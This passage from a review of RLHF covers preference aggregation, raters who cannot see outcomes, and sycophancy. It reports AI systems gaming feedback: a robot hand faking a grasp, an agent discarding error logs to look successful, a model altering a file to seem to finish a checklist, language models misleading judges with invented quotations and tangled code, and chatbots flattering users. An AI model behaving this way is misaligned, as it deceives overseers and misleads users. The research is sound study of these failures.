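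RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues showed that, without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion grows at least in proportion to $\beta$ and at most with its square. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) has since lowered the upper bound to exactly twice the minimum, or about 5 when $\beta$ is 5.

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model rarely gives, so the scores of the other two answers depend on how they do against it. An answer that a tiny minority loves can then score higher than one that most people like mildly, and the KL limit prevents the policy from switching to the popular answer.

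These are worst cases, and an ordinary dataset may be far from them. More comparisons from each person would also help. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many times each person must compare the same two models on the same task to recover the ranking by average value. The number grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two models' averages, so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats. They prove that no method can improve on this growth. But people seldom give repeated votes. A January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each across all tasks.

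### Separate models for separate groups

If groups want different things, a developer can train a model for each. Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of a language model, one for each group, and estimate from each rater's choices how likely that rater is to belong to each group. They train each copy mainly on the choices of its group's likely members, then repeat both steps. On simulated raters based on opinion polls from four countries, this method was 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate than a single model for Britain and Pakistan, but 1 to 2 points less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The developer also has to store several models and decide which one a new user should get.

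Chidambaram and colleagues therefore also merge the copies into one policy that limits the largest shortfall of any group relative to its own model. In the same test, this shortfall fell from 3.18 with ordinary training to 1.73. Maximising the reward of the worst-off group would require knowing which group that is, and comparisons cannot show this because they leave the zero point of each group's reward undetermined. Measuring shortfalls avoids this problem. Shirali and colleagues prove that, among rules that combine the groups' rewards for one answer at a time, only weighted averages avoid this kind of ambiguity.

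Results are better when the developer knows the groups in advance. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that uses each user's group memberships, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure the result. In the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees was worth 1.08 times what the policy provided, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning, which ignores groups. However, the method requires users' group memberships both in training and in use, and it cannot protect a group that nobody defined.

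### A spread of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues predict a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide spread suggests that something hidden affects people's choices. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The model had no information about which instructions raters had followed.

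The policy can then avoid disputed answers by maximising a low point of the distribution, such as the score that an answer exceeds 99 per cent of the time. On jailbreak prompts, the standard model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time, and this cautious scoring reduced the rate to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy on helpfulness fell two points to 66.2 per cent. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, because the same model without it scored the harmful answer higher 32.1 per cent of the time. But cautious scoring penalises any answer that divides people, which could include a frank assessment of someone's novel.

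### Weighting raters by reliability

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that ordinary training treats a 3-to-2 vote like a 5-to-0 vote. Their method estimates the correct label for each comparison and the reliability of each rater, using each estimate to improve the other. Pairs on which reliable raters agree then count more in training, though an evenly split pair still keeps half the maximum weight. They report that it outperforms standard methods.

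The method assumes that each comparison has a true preference. That is reasonable when a rater has overlooked a factual mistake, but when raters differ in their values, the method can score some of them as less competent. Suppose three raters always prefer the kind answer and two always prefer the informative one. The estimates could fit these votes perfectly by treating the three as always right and the two as always wrong. Weighting raters by whether they give the same answer when shown a comparison again would not penalise the minority in this way.

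### Choosing the voting rule openly

A reward model already acts as a voting rule, so developers could deliberately choose a different rule. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. With one comparison per person, it achieves the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues prove possible. This holds with or without a KL limit and however the developer samples the pairs, but the resulting policy can still choose randomly among different answers.

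Copeland's rule picks the answer that beats the most rivals by majority vote. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for it as for Borda. Copeland's rule ignores the size of each victory, but its choice does not depend on how often a pair appears once there are enough votes to establish the majority. Plurality, which counts only first choices, can do far worse because similar answers split the vote.

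With only two options and firm votes, Borda, Copeland, plurality and Nash learning all choose option X because it wins 60 per cent of the time. None of these rules helps the 40 per cent who lose 10 from X.

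## When raters cannot see what matters

In one of the 2017 experiments, the researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The policy instead learned to put the hand between the camera and the ball, so the hand only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI reports dealing with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

The raters were watching a flat video, in which a hand in front of a ball can look just like a hand around it. They could mistake one for the other even if they were honest, agreed with one another and would have given the same answers a week later.

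### How a fake grasp earns reward

Suppose that early in training, when the hand moves almost at random, it grips the ball once in a thousand attempts and blocks the camera's view of it once in fifty. A rater compares a clip in which the hand blocks the view with one in which it is nowhere near the ball, and picks the first because it seems to show a grasp. The reward model then rewards that hand position more, and reinforcement learning makes it more common in the next clips.

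Eventually a rater may see a real grasp next to a fake one. The two look alike, so raters split evenly and the reward model learns to score them equally. The real grasp is harder to learn because it takes precise control of several fingers rather than just the right position. Since both earn the same reward, training does not favour the real grasp.

Even a reward model that received the exact coordinates of the hand and the ball would learn to reward the fake, because its labels come from people who saw only the video. More comparisons would not help, as with any bias that raters share. A few raters will notice a subtle difference in the video and vote accordingly, but none can respond to a difference the video doesn't show.

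Language models can exploit the same gap. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) mentions an experiment in which a model altered a file, undetected by the evaluator, so that the model appeared to have completed a checklist. However, the evaluator was a program, not a person.

### What a rater makes of an empty log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of the problem. Their rater sees only an observation $o$, such as a video or a log file, and forms a belief about what really happened. The rater then compares the returns they expect under that belief, using the usual logistic curve. The return that a course of events $s$ appears to have is

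$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Here $G$ is the true return, $o(s)$ is what the rater sees when $s$ happens, and $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability the rater assigns to $s'$ after seeing $o$. If each course of events $s$ always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore the one that looks best to the rater.

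In their main example, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater reads only the log. The agent can stop after the drivers, install CUDA normally so that any error appears in the log, or install it with an added command that discards error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who finds no mention of CUDA in the log thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure.

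| What happened | True return | Return as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error discarded | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

The last two rows produce the same log, so both look like the average of −5 and 1. Averaging over success and failure gives the value of each policy:

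| Policy | True average | Average as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and discard errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF therefore selects the policy that discards errors, even though the rater in this example believes there is a hidden failure behind half of all silent logs. RLHF would stop favouring this policy only if the rater put that share above 83 per cent, because they would then rate a silent log below a logged error.

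Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it, with or without intent, if it looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does and makes the rater overestimate its return by more on average. In the example, the rater overestimates the return by 3 points when a failure is hidden. Failures happen half the time, so the average overestimate is 1.5 points, compared with zero for honest logging.

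A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installation works only 10 per cent of the time, so that stopping is best, and the rater is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is still worth 1, but the rater now values it at −4.4. The rater correctly values trying to install CUDA with errors logged at −2.5, so that option looks best. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, only because the log will show that the agent hid nothing.

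They call this second failure *overjustification*, in which a policy reduces the rater's underestimate at the expense of the true return. Their example is a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser learns more about the work, but the work suffers because there is no time left to plan what to do next.

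Lang and colleagues prove that if each course of events always produces the same observation, and RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. RLHF would not make this mistake if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly which policy was running, because the rater would then know what a silent log meant. Real raters lack that knowledge because the policy changes throughout training.

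### Correcting for a known blind spot

A developer who knows what raters believe can put those beliefs into the fitting formula and try to recover the true return. This works only if different return functions would lead to different choices. Adding a function $D$ to the true return changes none of the rater's choices if

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, D(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

If the only such $D$ a per-step reward could produce is zero everywhere, the comparisons determine the return up to a constant. Otherwise, no amount of data will determine it.

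The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have discarded an error, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, a reward function could add 100 points to success with errors discarded, subtract 100 from success with errors logged, and still fit every comparison. A policy trained on it would discard errors, even though the developer had modelled the rater's beliefs correctly.

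In a second example, the return can be recovered. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work, with settings that log only errors. If the log shows only the Python installation, the rater cannot tell whether NumPy installed quietly or the agent stopped. The other logs are unambiguous and, because rewards add up over steps, they determine the value of stopping after Python. The rater's opinion of the ambiguous log then gives the value of the quiet installation.

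Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four versions of these examples, using a synthetic rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training produced the wrong policy in all four, while corrected training produced the best policy in three. The researchers attribute one of those three to luck, because the theory predicted that the comparisons would not determine the return. They also prove that when the comparisons do determine the return, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the result.

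Nobody assigns a probability to every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of a few features that people care about. If a rater approves of a clip because they think the hand is holding the ball, the approval should count in favour of holding the ball, not whatever the hand was actually doing. Their theory also covers raters who see everything but lack the skill to judge it, such as someone who reads a mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is correct.

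Some uncertainty can remain here too. If a rater assumes that the hand is being gentle whenever they think it has a grip, we cannot tell from their answers how much they value each one separately. Lang and Forré prove that the uncertainty disappears when the rater's beliefs vary in enough independent ways to cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

The practical difficulty is finding out what raters believe. Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from a large AI model, but they have not tested this. In simple cases, a developer who understands the raters' mistake can correct it more easily by changing what they see. Once the 2017 researchers knew that raters were misjudging depth, they could draw lines in the scene without changing the reward formula.

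### A test on reading and programming

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether RLHF teaches language models to mislead people. The experiment used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

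The reading task had two versions. One used a reward model trained on people's earlier judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other used a reward model trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming task rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers could read the passage and had three minutes per question. The ten programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

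| | Change in how often people approved | People's error rate | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any version. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward model, people judged their answers less accurately than they would have by tossing a coin.

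Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the raters were not simply putting in less effort. After training, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong choices and invented more convincing quotations. The programming model wrote tangled code that raters found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones.

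Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the ordinary rewards. This suggests that flaws in the ordinary rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the answers misleading.

### The reward model never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and argue that much of the effect may come from serious bugs. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they repeated the reading task, their trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The published model from before reinforcement learning already answered B in 88.5 per cent of cases.

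Chandna and colleagues found that neither reward model received the passage. Each received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check the argument or the answer against the passage. The policy received at most 482 tokens of the passage because the code truncated it. When they used GPT-4o to assess the shortened passages, it rated 86 to 88 per cent as lacking enough information to settle the question.

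They then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

Another run kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text matters. But accuracy no longer fell as the learned reward rose, the pattern that had originally indicated exploitation of the reward model. The exploitation disappeared while the information was still missing, which contradicts the claim by Chandna and colleagues that the missing information entirely explains the exploitation in their simulations. The change of model or prompts must have made a difference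 too, but they did not test those two changes separately.

They did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model, though they expect the same faults to affect it. They did only some exploratory checks on the programming task. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read.

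The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. People with little time cannot check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article represents them. Widely used training software also commonly shortens inputs, and smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else. The team never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. It maintains that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepts that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

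The reply is only partly convincing. A hurried reader sees some of the passage, as the readers in the human study did, but the reward model was given none of it. Raters' limited time does not explain why the policy lacks the text it has to answer questions about. The paper also attributes its results to "standard, innocuous practices", but a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to train a model this way on purpose.

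Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that the paper never mentions the missing information. An appendix lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model, and the passage is not among them. But the list also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so few readers would have noticed the problem.

### What the human study still shows

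The reanalysis does not change the human judgments. People who had the passage and a financial incentive to be right accepted far more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained than before. The experiment is therefore good evidence that if the reward depends on how convincing an answer sounds and cannot depend on whether it is true, training can produce answers that also fool people who have more information than the reward model had. This is more worrying than a policy that exploits only the reward model, because a person checking a few answers by hand might not notice the errors.

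The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. When the reward model could read the passage, accuracy improved by 23 points, probably because answering correctly became an easier way to earn reward than arguing well for the wrong answer. Chandna and colleagues consider the general risk plausible, especially for future models, but think the experiment exaggerates its size.

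The programming result has held up better. Its reward came from two easy tests, which were a reasonable imitation of what the raters did, and the trained model's programs passed easy tests but failed harder ones. The shortened problem descriptions might account for some of this, but nobody has rerun the experiment with the full descriptions.

### Evidence helps more than verdicts

Developers can also give raters better information. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Online workers without special fact-checking training judged whether each sentence was accurate. They were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. An AI system that searched the web and judged the same sentences was right 87.7 per cent of the time.

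The AI was much less reliable when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Using human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided raters in this round were right 69.3 per cent of the time. Raters who saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3 per cent of the time. No other kind of help clearly improved accuracy.

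Showing raters the reasoning and the verdict as well raised their accuracy from 71.3 to as much as 86 per cent when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than they would have alone. Evidence without a verdict raised accuracy to 79.3 per cent when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

In a further round where raters saw evidence, the combined accuracy of humans and AI was 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent in the first round. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because many raters had taken part since the first round. In a later round, experienced raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3 per cent. By then the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made raters less accurate.

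The study measured accuracy against labels from more careful human raters. It therefore shows how to bring ordinary raters closer to the careful ones, but not whether the same help would work on questions that even careful raters get wrong.

### Two advisers and a look ahead

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, shows the rater arguments for both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI systems or a consultancy, in which a single AI argued for one answer. Judges with mainstream views and judges sceptical of the scientific consensus were both more accurate after a debate. They also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often after a debate, while consultancy tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right.

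Jain and colleagues also tested a simple form of debate, with one argument for each verdict and no replies. It neither helped raters when the AI was right nor harmed them when it was wrong. This is compatible with the COVID-19 result, because that study compared debate with one-sided advice, while Jain and colleagues compared it with no advice. Debate may be safer than one-sided advice but no better than no advice.

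Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI model may lose the benefit of debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference, which matters wherever an AI model compares answers in place of a human rater.

Debate and quoted evidence help with facts that somebody can already look up, but they help less with advice whose quality depends on what happens next. Suppose a shop's chatbot assures a customer that a printer will work with an old computer. The customer gives a high rating straight away, then learns at home that it doesn't. *RLHS* (2025) argues that immediate ratings reward a chatbot for raising people's expectations, and proposes showing raters a simulated outcome first. Here, the rater would see the simulated customer try to connect the printer before judging the advice. The rater no longer has to predict the outcome,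 but the feedback is only as good as the simulation. If the simulation wrongly shows the printer working, the chatbot still gets a high rating.

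## When raters systematically prefer the wrong thing

A user asks a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can. One reply agrees, and another explains that muscle can shrink but cannot become fat. A rater may know that the second reply is right and still choose the first, because contradicting the user seems unkind. A chatbot trained on such choices can learn to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Raters may also overvalue long answers or a confident tone.

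Neither more labels nor better evidence corrects a systematic preference for the wrong option, because the rater already sees the error and prefers that option anyway. More labels can average out occasional slips, and better evidence can fill gaps in the rater's knowledge.

### Why a good fit gives no warning

Suppose raters give each answer credit for its quality, $q$, and extra credit, $b$, if it agrees with the user. The log-odds of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 are then

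$$(q_1 + b\,a_1) - (q_2 + b\,a_2)$$

where $a$ is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that does not. This is a difference between two scores, so a Bradley–Terry reward model can fit the choices perfectly, and neither a search for cycles nor a retest reveals anything unusual. The model will also predict new choices well, because the same raters make them.

If raters give an answer 1 point for being accurate and 1.24 for agreeing with them, they choose the agreeing answer over the accurate one 56 per cent of the time. The reward model learns to score the agreeing answer 0.24 higher, but the choices between those two answers don't show why raters preferred it. To detect the bias, researchers need other information, such as a fact-check or a description of how the answers differ.

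### Agreement in the preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A weighted sum of these features correctly predicted the raters' choices for 71.3 per cent of new pairs, about as accurate as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

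Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. All else equal, no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, so the preference for agreement was small.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared a persuasive answer that agreed with each one to a truthful answer. The preference model rated the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent figure probably exaggerates the model's bias towards agreement, because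 the agreeing answers also gave details that the bare corrections lacked.

Crowdworkers also generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes may have come from missing information, as with the raters Wen and colleagues studied, rather than from a wish to please.

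Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for answers that validate the user is smaller and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three datasets validated the user's claim. The grader matched the majority of human judges 92 per cent of the time on a test set.

| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
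|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference was reasonable. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, the more agreeable answer lost more often than it won on these claims, by 2.3 points.

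Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the simple explanation that chatbots flatter people because raters generally prefer flattery. However, they did not train a model on the data, and they note that even sensible choices by raters could teach a reward model to favor agreement with wrong claims. If most users' claims are valid, the model may learn that agreement is good in general and reward it even when the user is wrong.

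### Separating length from quality

Length is easier to measure than agreement, but it poses a similar problem because a longer answer may win by containing more useful information. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that their trained models wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones they were compared with. Correcting for length lowered the models' win rate by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time, so better writing probably explained most of the advantage.

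In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues trained language models with a reward based only on response length. This reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over the starting models. They traced RLHF's reliance on length mainly to the reward models, which had learned length biases from the preference data.

The usual way to separate the two effects is to add length to the formula for the choice:

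$$\log\frac{P_1}{P_2} = (r_1 - r_2) + \gamma\,(L_1 - L_2)$$

Here $L$ is the length of an answer and $\gamma$ is the advantage each extra word brings. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time when it is 100 words longer, $\gamma$ is about 0.004. With $\gamma$ set to zero after fitting, the model predicts what raters would choose if the answers were equally long.

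In 2024, Dubois and colleagues corrected for answer length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' answers. Before the correction, one chatbot's win rate ranged from 22.9 per cent when it was told to be brief to 64.3 per cent when it was told to be wordy. After the correction, the range was 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. The correction works only if the data include enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better. It can also overcorrect, because holding length constant removes credit for useful detail that needed the extra words.

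### From a lean in the labels to a gap in the reward

A six-point lean sounds harmless. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes such a lean matter. They take prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Their measure of the raters' lean is

$$B = \text{average of } \log\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}$$

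The average is over pairs with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, because only those pairs show how raters weigh agreement against correction. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and there are unlimited comparisons, $B$ equals the average learned reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones.

Counting wins would give a different result. If 90 per cent of agreeing answers beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent are so crude that they win only 1 per cent of the time, agreement wins 54 per cent of comparisons. But the average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

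When the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately true, a positive $B$ guarantees a reward gap only if $B$ is large enough. Suppose all the choice probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average. Shapira and colleagues' bound then guarantees that the reward favours agreement if $B$ is above 0.22. A lean of 56 to 44 gives a $B$ of 0.24, just above that threshold.

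### How a slight lean becomes a large share of the answers

The next step is to train a policy on this reward. With the KL penalty from the RLHF formula, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting policy agrees with the user in a share $p$ of its answers, the trained policy agrees in a share

$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

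where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over correcting ones. Sycophancy increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

In the simplest case, all answers that agree with a false belief have one score and all answers that correct it have another. If the starting policy agrees 20 per cent of the time and raters choose the agreeing answer in 56 per cent of comparisons, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $(56/44)^{1/\beta}$. The last column shows the result if raters instead choose the correcting answer in 56 per cent of comparisons.

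| Price of moving, $\beta$ | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share that agrees after training, 56% lean to agreement | Share that agrees after training, 56% lean to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 24% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 29% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 74% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 124 | 97% | 0.2% |

With a weak penalty, a policy that usually corrected the user ends up agreeing almost every time. This happens even when raters are close to evenly split, because the policy is trained to maximise the reward rather than reproduce the split. If raters lean slightly towards correction, the same process makes the policy more truthful.

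The result also depends on the starting policy. If that policy agrees with a particular falsehood 0.1 per cent of the time, training with $\beta$ at 0.1 raises that to just 1.1 per cent. Beliefs the starting policy is unsure about are therefore the most vulnerable.

Rare high-scoring answers can reverse the effect when scores vary within a group. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95 per cent of corrections score 0 and the remaining 5 per cent, which are unusually clear and tactful, score 4. The average reward favours agreement by 0.8 points. If the policy again starts by agreeing 20 per cent of the time, it agrees 24 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 2, but only 16 per cent when $\beta$ is 1 and 1 per cent when $\beta$ is 0.5, because a lower $\beta$ shifts the policy further towards the excellent corrections. Similarly, a few exceptionally charming falsehoods could make the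 policy agree more often, even if corrections scored higher on average.

### What the experiments measured

To see how common such reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's opinion, such as a tentative answer or a challenge to the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the supportive answers had the higher average score.

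They then sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

These results support the account of optimisation better than the account of raters. The researchers started with trained reward models and did not measure how strongly the comparisons used to train them favoured agreement. A reward model that scores agreement higher would also be expected to select more answers that agree, although the selected answers came from a different model than the answers used to measure the gap in scores.

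The 30 to 40 per cent figure is uncertain too. The supportive and accurate answers may have differed in tone, confidence or length, which the researchers did not control for. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is not a fault. On most prompts, the reward favoured correction.

### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

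$$\lambda = \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

or zero if $m_1$ is not larger than $m_0$. In the example with two fixed scores, $\lambda$ is 0.24 for every value of $\beta$, which exactly cancels the raters' lean. They prove that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, this correction gives the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It therefore preserves as much as possible of what the policy learned from other preferences.

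The penalty only brings agreement back to 20 per cent in the example, which matters because Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was already present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. A developer also needs to know which of the users' beliefs are false and needs a program that recognises agreement, including agreement by hint or omission. A policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes. Finding a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one penalty for all false beliefs.

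They did not test the correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. It is unclear how much the minimal version would preserve in practice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved a different kind of feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

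OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably contributed. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

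Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, gave more weight to the positive numbers, and released the update. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

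Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes differ from paired comparisons by hired raters because a user judges a single answer to their own question and chooses whether to vote. The episode is therefore not evidence that the method of Christiano and colleagues makes chatbots sycophantic. OpenAI's account suggests that its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, but the company did not disclose what that signal consisted of. OpenAI also did not publish a run without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much adding that data contributed.

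The case is better evidence about testing. Trials with users measured the same approval that the new reward signal rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. Testing a reward model on new choices by the same raters has the same weakness.

Users' approval can also be a poor guide to their interests. A study in *Science* by Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues found that 11 language models affirmed people's actions 49 per cent more often than other people did. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, experiments with 2,405 participants showed that one sycophantic exchange made people up to 28 per cent less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict. Participants still preferred the sycophantic models. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* adds that making the tone more neutral while keeping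 the content the same made no difference.

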